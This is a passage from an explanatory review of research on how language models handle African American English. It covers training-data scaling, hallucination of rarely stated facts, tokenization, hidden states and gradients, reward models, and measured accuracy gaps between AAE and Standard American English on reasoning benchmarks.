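Under this model, even a developer who cares only about average error should give small groups a larger share of the training data than their share of users. Let γ_g be group g's share of users. Rolf and colleagues prove that if p is the same for every group, average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). With the constants above, a group that makes up 9% of users should make up about 14% of the training data.

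Each group's share of the training data can also change if a company retrains its system on what its users write. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier with two groups of equal size, in which users who got worse results were more likely to leave. Chance differences in accuracy made one group shrink slightly, the next model was less accurate for that group, and after 500 rounds the group had almost disappeared from the data. The simulation shows how this could happen, but it isn't evidence that it has happened with any chatbot.

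### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

The scaling model fits real data only roughly. Rolf and colleagues tested it on five datasets, including photos of skin lesions, book reviews and census records. The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but the estimated p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, and very different constants could fit the same results. In one experiment, they used small random samples of book reviews to predict the best mix of groups for a larger dataset. Across ten samples, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost zero to 82%.

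More data from other groups did not always help. One collection supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving it out improved the model's results on the remaining images, although under the scaling model a larger n never hurts.

A stronger challenge comes from *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The study took models that already had some training and trained them further on 11 mixes of data, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% while the total amount of data stayed fixed. The tasks were binary classifications of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Including a group's data clearly helped some groups but not others. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training had included none of them, while a chest X-ray model did equally well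 on older patients whether or not its further training had included any.

The distance between groups in the model's internal representations helped predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. The usual explanations did not, since groups that had been rare in the earlier training data, or on which the model had started out badly, often gained nothing. Alloula and colleagues prove a limited version of the link between distance and benefit, for the case where only the model's last layer changes. If the two groups' representations differ by at most ε among examples with the same correct answer, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate, a new mix of training data can shift accuracy on either group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

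In two larger X-ray models, balancing the data by the type of image raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing it by race or gender had little effect. This is consistent with the scaling model, in which σ can be zero for a group whose data adds no new information. A small share alone therefore doesn't prove there is a problem. The additional training started from models that may already have been trained on data from every group, which could hide some of the benefit of a larger share. When the researchers trained models from scratch, they found the same pattern with larger effects.

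For chatbots, the result suggests that adding data would improve accuracy more for dialect than for race. A language model has to represent the difference between AAE and SAE to predict the next word, so more AAE text should help it with AAE. Adding text by Black authors who write in SAE may do little for accuracy, though it could add facts and topics that the corpus lacks. Both predictions are extrapolated from results on classifiers, and Alloula and colleagues leave the question of how to mix training data for language models to future work.

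### From classifiers to language models

The closest test on language models compares languages instead of dialects. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 100 models on 23 languages from five families. The loss on a family was proportional to s^(−γ), where s is the family's share of the training text and γ is a constant for that family. Halving the share raised the loss by about 5% for Germanic languages and 10% for Indic ones. These fits cover shares of 25% and above, so they can't safely predict the loss at a share of 0.1%.

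He and colleagues found that γ stayed the same as the models and datasets grew. If so, having a small share of the data brings the same percentage penalty at any scale, whereas in the worked example the gap keeps shrinking as the corpus grows.

Training on one language also helps a model with related languages. When He and colleagues split the Indic languages into two groups, more text from one lowered the loss on the other. Such help can also cross language families, contrary to what they assumed. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) found that Japanese text helps a model with Chinese because the two languages share much of their written vocabulary. AAE and SAE overlap far more than Japanese and Chinese do, so a model should be much better at AAE than the dialect's tiny share of the corpus would suggest. Adding a language can help a model with other languages through this sharing but hurt it by taking up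 capacity, so *ATLAS* (2025) treats the two effects separately.

Older results on African American English suggest that larger models don't remove the gap. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) tested its Gopher models on tweets that a classifier labeled as African American-aligned or White-aligned. As the models grew, perplexity fell at about the same rate for both sets, but it was higher on the African American-aligned tweets at every model size. *Paloma* (2023) found many words that a larger model predicted worse than a smaller one, but only in the African American-aligned tweets.

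This looks more like the constant penalty of He and colleagues than the shrinking gap in the worked example. However, those experiments varied model size, while the worked example varies the amount of data. Some of the gap may be impossible to remove. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which used the same collection, quotes a tweet containing "JUS KUZ I WANNA TALK TO HER". Writers who spell words in several ways are harder to predict even for a reader who understands them perfectly, and that difficulty belongs in δ. The collection includes only tweets that the classifier labeled with more than 80% confidence. The classifier relied partly on wording, so the collection probably favors the most distinctive tweets. A perplexity gap is therefore a sign of unequal learning, but its size doesn't show how much worse a chatbot's answers will be.

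### Facts that a corpus states only once

A model can apply the grammar it learned from one sentence to another, but it can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyze the false but plausible statements that result, usually called hallucinations. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

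Their main result on such facts uses the *singleton rate*, the fraction of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of items seen only once. A corpus with many facts stated once probably lacks many others. A model trained to match the corpus will still produce dates for people whose birthdays are missing, because texts about birthdays usually give a date.

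The bound assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model's probabilities match the training data. It applies to the model before later training, which could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

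One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, guessing raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points.

Gu and colleagues found a related threshold using real questions drawn from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes. They used the page views of each subject's Wikipedia article to estimate how often the subject appears on the web. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer reliably about less popular subjects. People whom few others write about are therefore the most likely to get false answers about themselves.

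### Are factual errors more common for some races?

If the web has less text about Black scientists than about equally accomplished white ones, chatbots should make more mistakes about the Black scientists. Direct evidence is scarce. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) counted hallucinations by race, but in answers to medical-style questions, not in facts about named people. According to its full title, such results "do not guarantee generalizable results".

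The indirect evidence concerns how much information exists about different groups. According to a study cited in the review *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), white people make up 37% of the people in Wikidata but 84% of the scientists and 71% of the engineers. Those figures partly reflect who has been able to enter these professions, so they don't measure how many people the database has missed. *SQuIREL* (2026) compared Wikidata's entries on Nigerian and British writers and found that citizenship affected the richness of a profile more than gender did. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) provides more direct evidence about model errors. Its method guesses a person's nationality by having a model recall famous people with similar names, and some wrong guesses matched the nationality of the people the model recalled. The researchers suspect that the model knew too few famous people from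 some countries, but they did not measure this.

Less training data may not always lead to more false answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) tested six families of open models in 30 languages and found that the hallucination rate, adjusted for answer length, seemed unrelated to how much text a language has online. But the study compared the languages of the questions, not the people the questions were about. It also used Wikipedia articles as references, so it left out subjects without a Wikipedia article.

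A direct test would ask a chatbot the same factual questions about people of different races and compare the error rates, first among everyone and then among people with similar amounts of coverage. Finding enough people whose race is recorded would be difficult. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that Wikidata recorded an ethnicity for only 78,065 of 6.5 million people, or 1.2%.

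## How tokenizers and hidden states treat African American English

A tokenizer also learns from frequencies, so a dialect that is scarce in its training text has little influence on which words become single tokens. Some spellings common in African American English (AAE) therefore break into more tokens than their Standard American English (SAE) counterparts. The difference is small and probably explains only a minor part of models' lower accuracy on AAE.

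### How byte-pair encoding splits a word

Most current models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?* The algorithm starts with single bytes, which in English text are single characters. It finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.

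Suppose the sample contains "building" 10,000 times and "buildin'" three times. The algorithm adds "in" early because so many words contain it, and "ing" soon after. It also adds "build", which occurs in "builds" and "building" too. Eventually "build" followed by "ing" is the most frequent pair left, so the algorithm adds "building" as a single token. The pair "build" and "in" is so rare that the vocabulary fills up before the algorithm merges it, so the finished tokenizer splits "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe.

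Before any merging, most tokenizers also split text at spaces and between letters and most punctuation, including the apostrophe in "buildin'". No merge can cross those splits, so with such a tokenizer the word would take at least two tokens even if it were the most common word in the sample.

The text used to build a tokenizer also affects how it splits words. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, built tokenizers from several collections of text. The one built from tweets kept "lmao" as a single token, while those built from Wikipedia and from medical abstracts split it into three.

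All of this concerns spelling. AAE grammar mostly uses ordinary words, so a sentence like "She be telling people she eight" has nothing unusual for a tokenizer to split. Researchers usually measure splitting by a text's average number of *tokens per word*, also known as fertility. The table uses an assumed count of three tokens for "buildin'" and one for every other word.

| Sentence | Words | Tokens | Tokens per word |
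|---|---|---|---|
| They are building a house | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| They building a house | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| They are buildin' a house | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| They buildin' a house | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

The AAE rule of dropping "are" always saves a token, so the text takes slightly less computation to process. In the last row, it also raises the number of tokens per word, because "are" took only one token. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always mean a longer text.

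### What extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and a model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at once. Speakers of varieties that tokenizers split into more tokens therefore pay more for the same content, and their text fills the context window sooner. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) discusses both problems for South Tyrolean German and Kurdish.

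The extra tokens AAE requires add little to the price of input and take up little of the context window. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured 1.22 tokens per word for English with a recent OpenAI tokenizer, a median of 2.29 for the African languages it tested, and 10.87 for N'Ko, a West African language written in its own script. The best available estimate for AAE, discussed below, is 0.07 tokens per word more than SAE, or about 6% of the English figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists a price of $5 per million input tokens and a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. At these rates, a million words of input would cost $6.45 in AAE and $6.10 in SAE. The context window would hold about 814,000 words of AAE or 861,000 of SAE, and few conversations approach either limit.

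A loss of accuracy would matter more, but it is harder to establish. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy across African languages, using ten models and five school subjects. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. In the 12 that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. At those rates, an extra 0.07 tokens per word would lower accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Even that estimate may be too high, because languages with more tokens per word also tend to have less training data, which itself lowers accuracy.

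*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) separates the two influences by comparing words on either side of a tokenizer's cutoff. A tokenizer adds words to its vocabulary in ranked order and stops at an arbitrary number, so the last words added resemble the first ones left out. In models with 850 million parameters, a word was about 2.7 times as probable with its own token as it would have been split in two. Splitting "buildin'" could therefore make it harder for a model to predict. The study measured word predictions, though, and a model can assign a spelling a low probability and still correctly answer a question that contains it.

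### Matched texts and their token counts

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) follows matched AAE and SAE texts through tokenizers, language models and reward models. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, not just in the tokenizer. Because Yang trained no models, the study can detect differences at each stage but can't measure how much each stage contributes to wrong answers.

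Yang first checked that the matched texts meant the same thing. Yang used a separate model, EmbeddingGemma, to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. Sentences that the Multi-VALUE program had converted into five dialects scored above 0.98 against their SAE originals. AAE tweets scored 0.92 against SAE versions that people had written, and unrelated texts scored 0.41.

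These scores rule out large differences in meaning but not small ones. Replacing 5% of the characters at random gave a similarity of 0.956, higher than the score for the human rewrites. A rewrite that wrongly turned "Sue be singing" into "Sue is singing" would probably also score well. The check covered only these two collections, while the study's accuracy and gradient results come from a third collection.

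Yang then ran the tweets through seven tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. All seven split AAE into more tokens per word, by 0.07 on average. The tweet pairs are the ones Hofmann and colleagues had used, and the SAE versions are also more formal, so some of that gap may not come from dialect.

Yang compared the total number of tokens in each dialect's version of the Multi-VALUE sentences. Appalachian English, AAE and Chicano English typically took more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. The order was the same for all seven tokenizers, probably because Multi-VALUE's rules add words for some dialects and remove them for others. Yang notes that the order loosely follows the incomes of the groups who speak these dialects, but that comparison has only six points and does not identify a mechanism.

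Dialects that used fewer tokens were not easier for the models to predict, so token counts are a poor guide to how unfamiliar a dialect is to a model. In Yang's measurements, typical perplexity on Singaporean English was 4.9 times that on SAE. The ratio was 4.0 for Indian English, 3.1 for AAE, and 2.1 for Appalachian English, which used the most tokens of the five varieties. A program generated the test sentences, and some may combine features in ways that no speaker would.

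### The accuracy gap in newer models

To see whether newer models still do worse on AAE, Yang reran ReDial, an earlier test with AAE and SAE versions of the same reasoning questions. The 1,200 questions cover algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning. Yang corrected errors in the questions and reworded some instructions, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Each model answered the questions once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the four subjects.

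| Model | SAE, with steps | AAE, with steps | SAE, without steps | AAE, without steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3, largest tested | 92.3 | 87.9 | 50.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 41.5 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 49.2 |
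| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 49.6 | 46.4 |

Every model did worse on AAE in both conditions, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 3.1 points lower on AAE, which means it gave about a third more wrong answers. Its accuracy fell in all four subjects, with the largest drop in logic, from 80.4% to 76.8%. A few scores for single subjects were higher in AAE. For example, Qwen 3 8B solved 74.7% of the planning questions in AAE and 68.9% in SAE.

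All of these gaps are larger than the 0.6 to 1.3 points that token counts would predict, based on the comparison of African languages. A test with damaged text suggests that the tokenizer matters even less. Yang altered the SAE questions by translating them or randomly changing their characters or capital letters. One version deleted 15% of the characters, which damages more than half of five-letter words and must break up far more words than AAE spelling does. Across nine models with up to 12 billion parameters, none of these changes lowered accuracy by more than 1.23 points, while AAE lowered it by 3.09.

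The damaged text did no more harm than the dialect, so split words are probably not the main problem. It is more likely that the models handle AAE grammar and phrasing worse, or that the AAE versions of some questions are less clear or differ slightly in meaning. The check on meaning didn't include these questions, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Reading one character at a time

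Yang also tested the tokenizer directly. A tokenizer's vocabulary includes single characters, so a researcher can bypass the merges and feed a model both "building" and "buildin'" one character at a time. If the way the tokenizer splits words caused the accuracy gap, the gap should then shrink.

Nine models answered the ReDial questions split into single characters. The accuracy gap between SAE and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The models were also less certain about what came next in the AAE version of 93% of question pairs, both with the normal tokenizer and with single characters. According to Yang's introduction, single characters narrowed this difference in uncertainty, but the detailed results show no consistent narrowing. The accuracy result is the same in both places.

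This kind of test is possible because many models can still process text that is split into unfamiliar tokens. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the method, tested three models on 20 benchmarks. When the text was split into single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62%. The split lowered Llama's and OLMo's performance more than dialect does, so a small effect on the dialect gap would be easy to miss in those two models.

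Models also seem to treat unusual token splits as misspellings. When Zheng and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word in an unusual split, and asked which was misspelled, it did little better than chance. The models in Yang's experiment may therefore have treated the SAE questions as misspelled too, which would make those questions a poor substitute for normal SAE. The effect could differ between dialects. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that tolerance for unusual splits varies widely between languages, and average losses ranged from 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B to 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

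A more basic objection is that the models had already learned from text split by the original tokenizer. If a model saw "buildin'" a few hundred times during training, always in three pieces, and learned little about it, feeding it the word as single characters later wouldn't make up for that. The test shows that how the text is split when the model reads it isn't the main cause of the gap, but it can't rule out lasting effects from training. Testing for those would require training models from the start with different tokenizers.

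Wegmann and colleagues trained small language models (110 million parameters) with different tokenizers. They tested the models on ordinary language tasks, then on versions that Multi-VALUE had converted into a mix of five dialects, including AAE. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, average accuracy fell from 81.7% on the original tasks to 79.7% on the dialect versions. Reducing the vocabulary to 500 tokens, which is much closer to reading single characters, barely changed the drop, with accuracy falling from 78.5% to 76.6%. Building the tokenizer from tweets didn't help either. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the tweet tokenizer, compared with 1.4 points with one built from Wikipedia.

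*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models of about a billion parameters each that were identical except for their tokenizers. It didn't test AAE, but it tested dialects of three other languages. Relative to the standard version of each language, accuracy fell by an average of 30% on Farsi dialects, 15% on Turkish ones and 12% on Italian ones. A model trained on raw bytes, with no merged tokens, lost similar amounts (29%, 15% and 15%, respectively). The choice of tokenizer seemed to matter in some cases, since the losses on Turkish dialects ranged from 4% to 31%. But each language had only 40 basic questions, so some of that range is surely chance.

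The tokenizer thus probably contributes to the gap without being its main cause. It could still matter most for nonstandard spelling, which Multi-VALUE largely leaves untested because it mainly changes grammar. A stronger test would train two models on the same text, identical except that one has a tokenizer that keeps common AAE spellings whole, and compare them on questions written by AAE speakers.

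### Dialect in the hidden states

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Later layers use these numbers to predict the next token. Yang took the hidden states from just before nine models answered a ReDial question and trained a simple classifier to identify whether the question was in AAE or SAE. It was right at least 99% of the time for every model. With single-character input, its accuracy ranged from 86.4% to 99.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

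The models' hidden states encode the dialect up to the point where they answer. That doesn't make the models biased, because even a model that handled both dialects equally well would need that information to predict the next word. The information would be harmful if it changed the answer to a reasoning question, but the classifier doesn't test whether it does.

Yang also compared the last-layer hidden states for SAE texts with those for altered versions of the same texts. The AAE versions were closer to SAE than 10 of 11 other kinds of alteration were, including most of the translations and random errors. Yet AAE reduced accuracy more than those 10 alterations did, so having hidden states similar to those for SAE did not ensure similar accuracy.

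### Training gradients

The most surprising result in Yang's study concerns gradients. The gradient of a text shows how each of the model's internal numbers would have to change for the model to predict that text better. To compare the gradients g and g′ of two texts, Yang used their cosine similarity:

similarity = (g · g′) / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

A value of 1 means both texts would change the model in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. If a model learned only from meaning, an AAE question and its SAE version should have nearly identical gradients.

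In nine models that had only been pretrained, the gradients for matched AAE and SAE questions had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated SAE questions. Changing the dialect therefore altered the gradient more than changing the whole question did. AAE was also harder for the models to predict, with an average loss about 0.56 higher, which corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

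Yang takes this as a sign that models find AAE harder to learn from than unrelated SAE text. But the measure is very sensitive to a text's surface form. Capitalizing every other letter of an SAE question, which doesn't change its meaning, lowered the similarity to 0.29, more than AAE did. The unrelated questions probably scored high partly because they came from the same test and shared its format.

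Model size also matters. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) introduced this use of gradients and found that in weaker models, gradients mostly reflect surface features such as language or capitalization. As models became more capable, texts with the same meaning had more similar gradients, even when one was a translation of the other. Yang's result came from models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so it may not hold for the much larger models behind leading chatbots.

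Different gradients aren't necessarily a problem either. They could mean that a model learns things from AAE text that it doesn't learn from SAE text, which would be a reason to include more AAE text. Across 10,800 comparisons, the similarity of a pair's gradients also had almost no correlation (−0.013) with whether a model answered both versions correctly. Yang uses this to show that hard questions don't explain the low similarity, but it also means that the low similarity doesn't explain the wrong answers.

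### Reward models on whole questions and single words

Finally, Yang tested ten reward models, which score replies during preference training. Each one scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE version of a ReDial question and once after the AAE version. Eight of the ten gave significantly different average scores for the two dialects, but they didn't consistently favor one. Taken together, the models favored SAE on algorithm questions and AAE on logic and planning questions, with no clear preference in mathematics. All the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

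Single words gave a different result. Yang had the reward models score individual tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models therefore don't simply penalize words associated with a dialect. But these words were not matched in meaning, so some may have scored lower because they are odd answers to the question in any dialect, as "Calculate" is.

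The test with whole questions has a different limitation, because it varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Preference training mostly depends on how a reward model ranks different replies to the same question. If an AAE question raises or lowers the scores of all its replies equally, their ranking stays the same and training is largely unaffected. The dialect would change what a chatbot learns only if it changed which reply scores highest.

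## Measured accuracy gaps between dialects and groups

When researchers ask chatbots the same questions in Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE), the accuracy gap on most tests ranges from almost nothing to 15 percentage points. Its size depends on the model, the subject, and who or what wrote the AAE version.

### Exam questions converted by a language model

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) found some of the largest gaps in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*. They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,850 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on 1,333 logic questions from another test, BIG-Bench Hard. A language model converted the questions to AAE using a prompt with rules and examples for 11 grammatical features. The models then answered both versions with step-by-step reasoning.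 The table gives the percentage of correct answers in SAE, then in AAE.

| Model | Science and math | Social science | Humanities | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.1 → 74.5 | 85.3 → 71.1 | 80.4 → 68.7 | 63.8 → 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2 → 57.4 | 70.8 → 62.8 | 66.3 → 58.7 | 42.5 → 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.1 → 54.4 | 67.1 → 54.8 | 65.2 → 50.6 | 41.3 → 38.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.1 → 46.1 | 61.3 → 50.1 | 58.9 → 47.3 | 34.3 → 33.6 |
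| Qwen 2.5 | 73.7 → 64.5 | 74.6 → 64.8 | 68.6 → 57.0 | 54.2 → 47.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 68.2 → 59.2 | 76.6 → 61.3 | 67.0 → 56.6 | 46.6 → 40.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4 → 43.6 | 57.5 → 51.1 | 53.2 → 48.9 | 46.6 → 39.9 |

Every score was lower in AAE than in SAE. The average drop was 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and math, and 4 in logic. In social science, GPT-4 Turbo gave almost twice as many wrong answers in AAE as in SAE. Its drop in logic was only 1.8 points, which is smaller than the margin of error on either score. Mistral, however, lost slightly more in logic than in any other subject.

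Zhou and colleagues also asked each of the seven models 100 of the MMLU questions ten times, and every model's answers varied more when the questions were in AAE. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 88% correct over the ten rounds in SAE and 76% in AAE.

Some of each gap could come from the converter, which may produce unnatural AAE or change a question's meaning. AAE speakers gave its output 7.97 out of 10 for realism and usually preferred it to an earlier converter's output. But they rated sentences that GPT-4 had made up for the purpose, and exam questions are harder to convert without changing something important.

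Zhou and colleagues also converted the AAE questions back to SAE and report that 93.7% kept their meaning. If the other 6.3% became impossible to answer, and GPT-4 Turbo would have answered all of them correctly in SAE, that would account for about 6 of the 14 points it lost in social science and all of its small loss in logic. The check could miss some damage, though, because a language model may repair an awkward question while converting it back to SAE.

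### Simpler explanations

The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in AAE. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 40.5 for readability on SAE questions and 48.5 on AAE questions. Using one fewer syllable in every ten words can produce a difference of that size. The other six models scored 4.6 to 11.2 points higher on AAE questions, and Llama 3.1's explanations went from college level to roughly high school level.

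The gap between dialects grew from 5.0 to 9.7 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its answer before explaining it. The explanations for the two dialects were about equally long.

A simpler explanation can be better. The formula also measures only the length of words and sentences, so an explanation that repeats the question's informal wording will score as easier even if its reasoning is just as thorough. However, the users in this experiment had not asked for simpler language. A student who writes in AAE would get a less academic explanation without knowing that a different one was available.

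### Problems rewritten by AAE speakers

People who speak a dialect can avoid many of the mistakes a converter makes. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite the 1,216 problems in ReDial, the reasoning test that Yang later corrected and reran. Annotators with computer science backgrounds rewrote the programming problems. Other AAE speakers checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that it kept the essential information.

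Lin and colleagues tested the models between September and December 2024, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by six of them. The first model, o1-preview, reasons step by step without being told to.

| Model | SAE, no instruction | AAE, no instruction | SAE, told to reason | AAE, told to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | – | – |
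| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 43.1 | 34.5 |

The gap was statistically significant for every model in the study except Llama 3 8B. Neither model size nor general ability predicted the size of the gap well, since o1-preview lost 2.6 points, GPT-4o lost 11.6, and the much weaker Llama 3 8B lost about one point.

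Most of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning problems, which ask how long a set of tasks will take when some can happen at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of them in SAE but 31.2% in AAE. They make up a fifth of the test, so they account for about 9 of the 11.6 points. When instructed to reason step by step, GPT-4o solved 66.2% of the AAE planning problems. Without that instruction, it may have worked through the SAE versions in steps but skipped steps on the AAE versions, including many it could interpret correctly.

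The unfamiliarity of the text doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either. Lin and colleagues added typos to the SAE problems until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions. The two larger models they tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, still did worse on the AAE versions.

Some errors came from misreading grammar or phrasing. When a problem began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name, GPT-4o treated this as a general remark and missed the instruction to use that name. Models also had trouble with quantities in phrases such as "half as much as he be runnin'".

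Human rewriting can change more than a problem's dialect. In one case, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which may be how a speaker would naturally put it but is also a vaguer instruction. A model that fails on the second version may have trouble with AAE, or it may have received less information. Only one annotator rewrote each problem, so ReDial can't show how much the results depend on such choices.

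Outright errors in the problems probably matter less. In Yang's corrected rerun, Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.4 points with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 4.9 in the original. Yang also tested GPT-5.5, which appears to be the newest model with a published accuracy score on AAE. No model released in the second half of 2026 seems to have one.

### How much depends on who wrote the AAE

The Multi-VALUE program produces AAE in a third way, by applying grammar rules automatically. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* and found much smaller gaps on MMLU than Zhou and colleagues had. GPT-4o mini answered 71.5% of the questions correctly in SAE and 69.2% in AAE.

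Mistral 7B took part in all three studies, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Who or what wrote the AAE | Test | SAE | AAE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | MMLU, all subjects | 61.3 | 59.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model | MMLU, science and math | 47.4 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| Language model | MMLU, humanities | 53.2 | 48.9 | 4.3 |
| Language model | MMLU, social science | 57.5 | 51.1 | 6.4 |
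| AAE speakers | ReDial, told to reason | 30.5 | 25.2 | 5.3 |
| AAE speakers | ReDial, no instruction | 29.7 | 21.4 | 8.3 |

The rule-based text lowered accuracy the least. The studies used different prompts and questions, and possibly different versions of the model, which could partly explain the ranking. Lin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying AAE grammar rules to their own SAE problems. Accuracy fell further as they added more features, but even the densest version lowered it less than the human rewrites did.

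One explanation is that grammar is only part of a dialect. Multi-VALUE can drop a copula, but it won't turn "encode the answer" into "wrap it up". Lin and colleagues looked for the tokens that best distinguished the human AAE from the SAE. The top five were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta", and several belong to everyday phrases that the grammar rules leave out. The frequency of such tokens in a problem predicted GPT-4o's losses somewhat better than the frequency of 12 well-documented AAE features, although both correlations were modest (−0.32 and −0.26).

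Text can also be unnatural without being hard for a model. For *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), linguists reviewed the database of English grammar behind Multi-VALUE and found that its rules often produced exaggerated or dated speech. A different converter that used the database had produced "Thou have any tips" for an Irish speaker. The study covered national varieties but not AAE. If the rules have the same problem with AAE, rule-based text may contain too much unusual grammar and too few everyday phrases.

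How densely a program applies the rules also matters. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, applied every dialect rule wherever it could and calls this "a deliberate worst case". Pan and colleagues used the program's default frequencies, which are meant to reflect how common each feature is.

Converting text into a dialect with a language model is riskier than converting it with rules, according to Harvey and colleagues, because language models tend to exaggerate the dialect and imitate it as an outsider would. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out phonetic spellings such as "dat", which an earlier converter had overused. They still found much larger accuracy gaps on MMLU than Pan and colleagues did. Without a version of the same questions written by AAE speakers, nobody can tell which result is closer to what those speakers would experience.

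The choice of statistic can also make a gap look larger. Pan and colleagues focus on questions that a model answered correctly in SAE. GPT-4o mini got 7.7% of those wrong in AAE, but its overall accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Those errors alone would have lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points, so the model must have gained back about 3 points on questions it got wrong in SAE and right in AAE, which the 7.7% figure leaves out. Any change of wording will flip some answers in both directions, so a statistic that counts only the losses will show a drop even if overall accuracy stays the same.

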